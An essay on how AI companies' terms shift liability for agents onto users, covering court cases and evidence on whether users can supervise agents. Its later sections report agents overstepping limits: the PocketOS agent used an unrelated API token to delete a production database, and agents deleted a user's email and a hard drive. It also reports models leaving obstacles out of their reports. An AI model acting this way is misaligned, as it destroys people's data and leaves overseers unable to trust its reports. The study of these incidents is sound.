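In 2026 several companies replaced general wording in their terms with clauses about agents. One was Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while their human creators watch. Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and Moltbook changed its terms within days. DigitalToday reports that the old terms left responsibility for agents' posts with the AI itself, while the new ones make users fully responsible for what their agents do. This applies whatever the user intended, and AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as covering agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

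Moltbook's old rule made the AI responsible. Software has no money to pay damages, so anyone an agent defamed or defrauded effectively had nobody to hold responsible. The new rule is better because it makes a human responsible, but only the user, who can be as young as 13. It is strange to make a teenager solely responsible for what an agent does overnight when one of the world's richest companies owns the site.

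X made a similar change more quietly. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) says that from 9 October users are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X said this better reflected existing responsibilities. *Terms of (Ab)Use* recounts that when people used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material earlier that year, X reiterated that only users were responsible for outputs. People who deliberately produce such material deserve blame, though that doesn't settle what responsibility X had. The new wording covers both these people and users whose agents post something they never wanted, although their positions are very different.

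The same update keeps a ban on class actions, in which many people with similar complaints sue together. The ban matters most when each person's loss is small.

Retailers have a different problem, because the agent in their shop may belong to someone else. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), last updated on 22 March, cover agents that customers allow into their accounts. Once both Target and the customer approve an agent, it can sign in, fill a basket, place orders and start returns within any limits the customer sets. Target treats the resulting purchases as the customer's own, so according to TechSpot, a customer whose agent orders the wrong items still has to pay for them. The customer has to review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised, and Target does not guarantee that an agent will "act exactly as you intend".

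The detailed terms are fairer to customers than that summary suggests. Customers can withdraw an agent's access at any time, and Target promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force, the evidence of authorisation, any account protections and the applicable law. A customer who set a $200 limit should therefore have a good argument for disputing the charge if the agent spends $900. But the terms are not entirely consistent, because one sentence covers only actions "within the scope of your approved permissions", while a later one covers purchases by any agent the customer has authorised, without repeating that restriction.

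Neither sentence helps much with the most likely mistake, in which the agent stays within its permissions but buys something the customer didn't want. If a customer asks for "enough paper plates for the party" and the agent orders 4,000, it still had permission to buy plates. Returning them may solve the problem if the customer notices in time.

Walmart's terms of May 2026 cover its own chatbots and other AI features. Customers "should review and verify the Output before making any purchases", and a chatbot's quoted price is not an offer to sell. Walmart supplies the AI, publishes the prices and knows what is in stock, so asking customers to catch the AI's errors is harder to defend than Target's position on other companies' agents. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to terms, lists revisions that Walmart made in September to payments, deliveries and the use of customers'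 content for AI training. Its summary, which a language model wrote, does not mention agents that customers bring themselves.

Banks are moving toward Target's position. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major American banks are warning customers that they could have to pay for an agent's errors, and *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens. A customer who can't get a refund from a shop will often try the bank next. If the bank also regards the purchase as authorised, the customer can only turn to the company that made the agent, which may owe no more than $100. Each company's position might be reasonable by itself, but together they leave the customer with the loss.

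### What business customers get

Organisations that buy AI services often have separate contracts, and some get protection that individuals don't. OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover them for certain claims related to output. Treude reports that the indemnity doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". It also doesn't cover beta features.

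The conditions seem sensible because they give customers a reason to leave the safeguards on. The indemnity may not help with an agent, however, because a promise about output might not cover an action, such as the deletion of files in the accounting firm's case. New agent features may also spend their first months in beta, when customers know least about how they fail.

Some business terms also deny that the AI company is the customer's agent. Loyal Agents found that, under OpenAI's business agreement, the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar denial. These clauses make it harder for business customers to argue that the company owed them the loyalty of someone acting on their behalf. The consumer terms for ChatGPT and Grok don't contain these denials, so individuals have a slightly better argument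 that they were owed this loyalty, though the caps limit how much they could recover.

Businesses are usually better able to accept harsh terms than individuals, because they can ask a lawyer to read them, negotiate if they are large enough, and buy insurance. Individuals may struggle even to tell which clauses apply to them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* found sections for enterprise customers mixed into every set of consumer terms it examined. Mistral's terms, for example, prohibited the "customer" from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, without distinguishing companies from private individuals. An individual who took that clause literally might not report an accident that regulators would want to know about.

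A small accounting firm sits awkwardly in the middle. It counts as a business, but it probably clicked "accept" like everybody else.

### The companies' case

AI companies have reasons for writing terms this way, some of them good. One is that they can see only part of what their customers are doing. All six services in *Terms of (Ab)Use* run automated checks on what users type or what the model produces, but a filter that detects a request for something illegal won't detect that a folder called "2019" holds another company's only records. The accounting firm was much better placed to know that.

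Users also choose the task and often the permissions. *Terms of (Ab)Use* concedes that it could be fair to hold users responsible for their inputs, because they alone decide them, but objects that users can't see how the filters work and so can't tell what will get their accounts suspended. It has a stronger objection to holding users responsible for outputs, which depend on the user's words but also on the model and on hidden instructions that the company adds to every conversation. When an agent misreads "old files", the user and the company have both contributed, and only the company can change the model.

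The financial argument against unlimited liability is that it would raise prices or close services down. At $20 a month, a subscriber pays $240 a year, so a single $200,000 claim would use up a year's revenue from about 833 subscribers. Whether a provider could afford this depends on how often such claims occur. If one subscriber in 10,000 caused such a loss each year, spreading the cost would add $20 a year to everyone's bill, before legal fees. At one in 500, it would add $400, which few people would pay for a filing assistant.

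So the argument could well be right for agents that often cause large losses. But customers most need protection from those agents, and a price that included the cost of the damage would deter people from using them. The argument also supports having a limit, but not setting it as low as $100. A company could accept liability up to $10,000, or offer a higher limit for a higher price, and still know roughly what it might owe.

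Finally, *Terms of (Ab)Use* acknowledges that warranty disclaimers are probably widespread in other services too, and AI companies may have copied what software firms have used for years. That makes bad faith less likely, but it doesn't make the clauses suitable for agents, which, unlike a word processor, can decide by themselves which documents to delete.

### Do the terms responsibilize users?

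Most consumer AI terms have both features that Renaud and colleagues identify. They require the customer to take a precaution, checking the output, and they leave the customer with the blame and loss if it fails. The clauses on sole responsibility and use at the customer's own risk assign the customer the blame and most of the consequences. The cap on the company's liability leaves the customer with nearly all of a large loss, even if the company is at fault.

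These signs are weaker in Target's terms. A customer decides what the agent may do, can revoke its access, and has some chance of winning a dispute. The person who chose to use the agent also bears most of the loss from an unwanted purchase.

Moltbook's terms are at the other extreme. They hold users responsible even for actions the users neither intended nor directed, on a site that exists to let agents interact without their users. It is hard to say what precaution would be enough, short of not using the site. *Terms of (Ab)Use* describes a similar difficulty for chatbot users, who can only change their inputs "and hope for the best", and calls the responsibilities placed on them unworkable.

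OpenAI's business indemnity covers only some claims, and only if the customer keeps the safety features switched on. A consumer version might require users to leave deletion warnings on and, if they did, make the company pay for files its agent deleted without asking.

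## Whom do those terms bind?

A contract can divide losses between the parties who agreed to it, but it can't take away a stranger's right to sue. Clauses that shift losses on to customers bind only the customers who accepted them, and even a generous indemnity for consumers would protect only those who signed up for it.

### The stranger's claim

The company that lost its records never clicked "accept", so the builder's $100 cap doesn't reduce its claim. Nothing the builder agreed with the accounting firm reduces it either. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that contracts between AI vendors and the businesses that deploy their agents "do not bind consumers or regulators".

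An indemnity works within this limit. If the other company sues the builder and wins, the builder can recover the $200,000 from the client, even if nobody accused the client of anything. Many indemnities also include a duty to "defend", which lets the builder make the client pay the builder's lawyers during the case.

The client would have some defences. Courts in many American states won't read an indemnity as covering a company's own negligence unless the wording makes this clear, and the builder was arguably negligent in selling its agent without mentioning the complaints about shared folders. Replit's clause covers any loss from a customer's use, which may or may not be clear enough, and the client would also have to pay to argue the point.

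Kim's *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* proposes treating harm to users differently from harm to third parties. Companies could still set codes of conduct for their products, but they would be strictly liable for harm to third parties. The other company would then not have to prove that the builder was careless. The client would benefit only if the rule also stopped the builder from claiming the money back from the client.

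It can be unclear who counts as a stranger to the terms. In 2024 a man sued Disney after his wife died following a meal at a restaurant at Walt Disney World. Disney argued that he had to take the claim to private arbitration because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but it dropped the argument after public criticism. If the company that lost its records had an account with the agent builder, the builder could try a similar argument.

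### When American courts enforce a click

The terms usually hold between a company and its customer. American courts generally ask whether the customer had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a federal appeals court held a passenger to Uber's terms, whether or not he had read them, because a link to them appeared just below the registration button on an uncluttered screen, with a warning that creating an account meant accepting them.

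*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) reached the opposite result. People downloading free software could see a reference to its licence only if they scrolled down past the download button. The court held that clicking the button didn't show agreement to terms they had no reason to know about.

A customer who did agree can still argue that a clause is unconscionable. Courts usually look for both an unfair process, such as a take-it-or-leave-it contract with surprising terms, and an unfair result, such as a clause that heavily favours the company. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court applying California law refused to send Ticketmaster's customers to arbitration under rules it found one-sided and nearly unintelligible.

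Unenforceable terms are not uncommon online, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), but they can be hard to challenge. A customer can hardly call a $100 cap surprising when several large AI companies have one. The client who lost $5,000 worth of files could easily spend more than that on a lawyer. Most customers will also assume that a doubtful clause is valid, so a company risks little by keeping one.

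### The European test

European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a clause that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to compare the consumer's position under the clause with the position under ordinary national law. The courts then ask whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the clause in individual negotiations.

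Suppose the accounting firm's client is a private individual in the EU, and the builder's carelessness causes them to lose family records worth $5,000. If national law would otherwise allow a claim for the whole loss, the $100 cap cuts that claim by 98%. It's hard to imagine the client agreeing to that if asked. The directive's list of suspect clauses includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a company performs badly, although a clause on the list is not automatically unfair.

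A court that finds the cap unfair has to disregard it and can't substitute a higher one. A company that sets its cap at $100 therefore risks having no cap, while a court might uphold a cap of $10,000.

The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. It doesn't cover the accounting firm, or a freelance translator who uses an agent for paid work. Courts also can't use it to review the price or main subject of the contract if the company has stated them in plain language. Separately, EU law forbids producers to contract out of product liability.

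### Terms that almost nobody reads

Both legal systems hold people to terms they haven't read, and hardly anybody reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

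Showing people the terms doesn't help much. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its terms would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses that shared their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and required them to hand over their first-born child.

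Skipping the terms is often sensible, because a customer who reads them can't change them. People might be more careful before giving an agent access to their bank account than before joining a free social network, but the software study observed real shoppers.

An agent can also accept a website's terms by itself, and the user may not know that those terms exist. Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that the user may then not be bound, and that the website may pursue the developer instead. They suggest that agents pause to show the user the terms, or at least keep a record of what they accepted. Pausing would make the contract easier to enforce against the user, but it seems unlikely to get users to read the terms.

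### When the agent buys the wrong thing

American law on electronic contracts is older than today's AI agents, but much of it fits them. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. As Proskauer explains, the UETA defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program someone uses to start actions or respond to electronic records without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew the terms. New York's own law doesn't mention electronic agents, but the federal E-SIGN Act does.

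Proskauer imagines a user who asks for "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and an agent that orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The UETA's official commentary treats the program as a tool and whoever uses it as responsible for the results, so the shop can probably hold the user to the order.

Under section 10 of the UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly when they learn of it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from the goods. Companies can't remove this right in their terms.

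The rule works well for someone who mistypes an order on a shop's website, but less well when the shopper has brought an agent of their own:

| What happens | Who makes the error? | Can the buyer cancel under section 10? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 to the shop's chatbot, which places the order at once | The buyer | Probably, if they report it promptly and return the goods unused |
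| The buyer makes the same mistake, but the chatbot shows the order and asks for confirmation | The buyer | Probably not, because they had a chance to correct it |
| The buyer's own agent orders 101 two-packs of dog food | The buyer's agent | Probably not |
| The buyer's own agent pays £250 for shoes despite a $100 limit | The buyer's agent | Probably not, though the shop's terms may help if the shop knew the limit |

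The dog-food buyer has two problems. They made no error in dealing with the shop's system, because their own agent did the misreading. The shop probably displayed a confirmation page, which the agent clicked through. Unless a court reads the rule more generously, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Their case is stronger if the shop had reason to know that something was wrong, as it might when a household that usually buys two boxes orders 101 two-packs.

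The tool comparison is also less convincing when someone other than the user designed the agent. According to the commentary, the intention behind an automated contract comes from the "programming and use of the machine", which assumes that the programmer and the user want the same thing. Proskauer points out that a developer could program an agent to favour one retailer even when its products are worse value. The user would still have to pay the retailer, but would have a stronger complaint against the developer.

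Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests a legal basis for such a complaint. The software can't legally be anyone's agent, but the company that operates it might be the user's. If so, the company would owe the user the duties of a human agent, including loyalty, even if its terms don't mention them. Keeping the dog food might weaken the user's claim, because it could count as approving the purchase afterwards. The terms would matter too, and their $100 cap might limit what a user who won could recover.

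### Google's AI summaries

Telling users to check an AI's work gives little protection to anyone else. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered this problem with AI Overviews, the summaries Google's AI writes in response to searches.

In January 2026, a Google search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced a summary linking the publisher to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The publisher and a related company said the summary had confused them with other businesses. When they emailed a complaint in February, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. About three weeks later, it asked for more information.

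Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites, and so was liable only if someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. On 28 May the court rejected this and held that the summaries were Google's own content, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting services didn't apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the summaries used their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves".

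Rejecting that defence makes sense under the second test that Renaud and colleagues propose, which is whether one person's failure harms others. A searcher who doesn't check the summary loses very little, but the publisher may lose a customer and can't make searchers check. Google warns searchers that the AI makes mistakes, but the publisher never agreed to accept those mistakes.

The ruling is an interim injunction, so it orders Google to stop making the statements but awards the publishers no damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported that the decision was not yet final. The reasoning may also apply less well to agents, because Google wrote the summary in response to a few search terms, whereas an agent's user chooses the task and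 often the permissions, and so has more to do with the result.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The third party can also be a shop that doesn't want the agent there. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it wouldn't allow this, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

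On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant off the site during the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent that allowed Facebook to shut out another company even though users had voluntarily given that company their login details.

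On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the panel reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains the technical facts behind this reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The panel was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports.

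The panel based its reasoning on who had accessed the site, so it left open whether a customer's permission can substitute for Amazon's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's caution: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel didn't consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

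On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a pop-up message about the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

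A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray recount that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal under the anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

But Amazon's customers are the people who most clearly agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Suing its own customers would be bad for Amazon's business, but it could easily close their accounts. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also gives developers an incentive to route agents through the user's computer, because then it is the user who "accessed" the site. Few users will know that this design choice affects their legal position.

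### Should informed parties be free to choose?

Courts may still have good reason to enforce the terms. If the agent builder and the accounting firm both know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, they can agree that the firm will carry that risk in return for a lower fee. If courts later rewrote such agreements, builders could not rely on them and would probably raise their prices. This argument doesn't require every customer to read the terms. If a minority compared terms and rejected bad ones, companies would have a reason to improve them for everybody.

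The argument is strong when a large company with its own lawyers negotiates with a developer, but much weaker for consumers. Bakos and colleagues tested the idea that an informed minority of readers can influence a company, and one or two readers in 1,000 is probably too few. Reading the terms would not be enough anyway, because they don't include how often the agent deletes the wrong files.

Informed parties can also make a deal at a stranger's expense. Suppose the firm agrees to take over all the safety checks in return for a lower fee and then does them badly, so that the other company has a good claim only against the firm. The firm could accept a $200,000 risk for a small discount, because it would never pay more than the $30,000 it has. The firm saves on its fee and the builder avoids a lawsuit, while the other company bears the rest of the loss.

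## Can users supervise the agents they are made responsible for?

A firm that agrees to do all the safety checks on an agent might do them badly because it is careless, or because the checks are too hard for any firm in its position. Terms that require users to review an agent's work assume that they are able to, and Renaud and colleagues' test of knowledge and skill is a way to check that assumption. Experiments and usage data from 2026 partly show whether users can do this work.

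To supervise an agent, a user has to see what it is doing, understand whether the action is right, have time to step in, and be able to stop or undo it. A user who sees an agent delete a folder and immediately recognizes the mistake still can't fix it if the folder can't be recovered. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who can at least read the commands an agent runs, so most consumers would probably do worse.

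### Seeing what the agent does

Many agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage. The user sees a short prompt with the command and approves or refuses it. These prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of them. That doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans, though a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else.

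Many users turn off the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People also approve fewer actions manually as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That could be a sensible way to work, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The study's text, in The Greek Courier's *Measuring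 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the move away from manual approval may just be users changing a default setting to suit themselves.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how often people miss something dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

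Anthropic published these numbers to support its own product, an automatic check called auto mode that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automatic check is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still misses 11%. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to resist malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

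Human review would have added very little to the automatic check. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's software now does much of the supervising, but the company's 2025 consumer terms leave users with the risk of the agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. That advice makes some sense despite the 13.6% success rate, because someone who knows that a particular change matters will probably look harder than someone facing their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

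### Understanding whether it is right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice errors in work that an agent presents as finished. Thirty-six people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

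Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. A ticked box confirming that the user has checked the output would therefore be weak evidence that the output is right.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only six people in one group and seven in the other. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that practice at delegating doesn't replace knowledge of the work. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so careful supervision can use up much of the time that an agent saves.

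A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. More encouragingly, the success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Real users seldom get such prompt feedback. An error in a tax file, for example, might not surface for a year.

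Working developers have similar trouble. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who find agents' code difficult to review and treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct. Developers who rely on tests in this way miss silent defects.

People who can't inspect an agent's work have to rely on its own report, which may leave things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. If the accounting firm's agent couldn't open one of the client's folders but reported that the filing was finished, the client would have no reason to check. The new models were not worse overall, since they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.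 OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, but few users would have known that those instructions were needed or how to write them.

### Stepping in and undoing the damage

According to the jc-aiwiki summary, half of Claude Code's turns take less than about 45 seconds, while the very longest ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Users have little time to react during short turns and find long ones tedious to watch. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked, which is understandable, since people use agents to free up time for other things.

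In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, while she watched. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, recounts that Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", though most users would have taken fewer precautions.

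Some products make it easier for users to take over. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, lets users take control of the browser themselves. But a stop button helps only before the agent has finished acting. Delaying an action after the agent requests it can be more useful, because it gives people time to notice the action. Nobody can delay every action, though, and an email that has reached the wrong person can't be recalled.

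### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live records those businesses relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the cloud provider, Railway, published its own a few days later.

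The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and says Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete data. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

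The volume belonged to the production system and also held its backups. The most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway had restored all the data by Sunday, using separate disaster backups it kept offsite. It did so within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

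Crane asked the agent why it had done this. In what Crane calls a confession, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Like any account that a language model gives of its own reasoning, this is weak evidence about the cause. One of the rules it quoted also covered only destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, not requests to delete a storage volume. Crane's most useful conclusion, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", so something outside the model has to block the dangerous action.

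### What each company could have prevented

PocketOS was the deployer, and whoever gave the agent its task was the user. The rental businesses had no part in the decision to use an agent.

| Party | What went wrong on its side | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway | Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach, and a regular copy stored elsewhere |
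| Cursor (agent builder) | Its agent used a token from an unrelated file and sent a deletion request without asking | A block on destructive requests that doesn't rely on the model following instructions |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Its model chose deletion as a way to fix a login problem | Training the model to ask before irreversible actions |
| Railway (cloud provider) | It deleted the volume at once and didn't make the token's powers obvious | A delay before deletion, and tokens with narrow powers by default |

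Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says there were narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. On either account, a customer in a hurry would probably have ended up with a token that had too much access.

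Railway's safeguard was the most dependable of the four, because it would have worked however badly the agent behaved. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Only requests sent by software, which an agent is likely to use, took effect immediately. Within a week, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for those requests. The delay is built into the service, so it protects every customer.

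Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. Its model made the bad choice, but models will sometimes make bad choices, and Anthropic controlled neither the token nor the deletion request. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

The rental businesses could not have done any of this. Nobody had told them about the agent, and they learned of the deletion when their records disappeared.

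### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over what the system did. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, early blame focused on the operators, although confusing instruments or automation had contributed to their mistakes.

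In the best-known case involving AI, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but had been looking down at a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

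Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, its employee, was the only person charged, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Vasquez bore some of the blame. Her job was to watch the road, and a driver who looked at a phone in an ordinary car would expect to face charges. But she had to monitor a system that nearly always worked, and people do this badly, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. Uber chose to depend on a person for this task and then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

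Users of AI agents could end up worse off than Vasquez, since an indemnity can make them pay as well as take the blame. In a statement to Leib about PocketOS, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been given a token with full permissions. That wording places responsibility for the agent on the customer, although Cooper also acknowledged that Railway's software had lacked the delay. Crane did not accept the blame quietly, and a post with 6.8 million views probably gave the companies a reason to respond, but few users could attract that much attention.

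### What users can do for themselves

The personal blog post *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) agrees that Cursor, Claude and Railway deserve blame for the deletion, but objects that Crane's account leaves out Crane's own share of the blame.

The objection has some force. Crane acknowledged in the post that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes its backups. A weekly copy kept with another company would have cut the apparent loss from three months of bookings to a week at most. It would also have protected against fires, hackers and employee mistakes, so PocketOS didn't need to understand AI to see its value. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the deployer, and deployers choose what their agents can access.

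Other users have accepted part of the blame. ICAEW describes a photographer in Greece, known as Tassos M, who lost the entire contents of a hard drive in 2025 after asking Google's Antigravity agent to sort some files. He admitted he had trusted the agent too much. A copy on a second drive would have saved most of his files.

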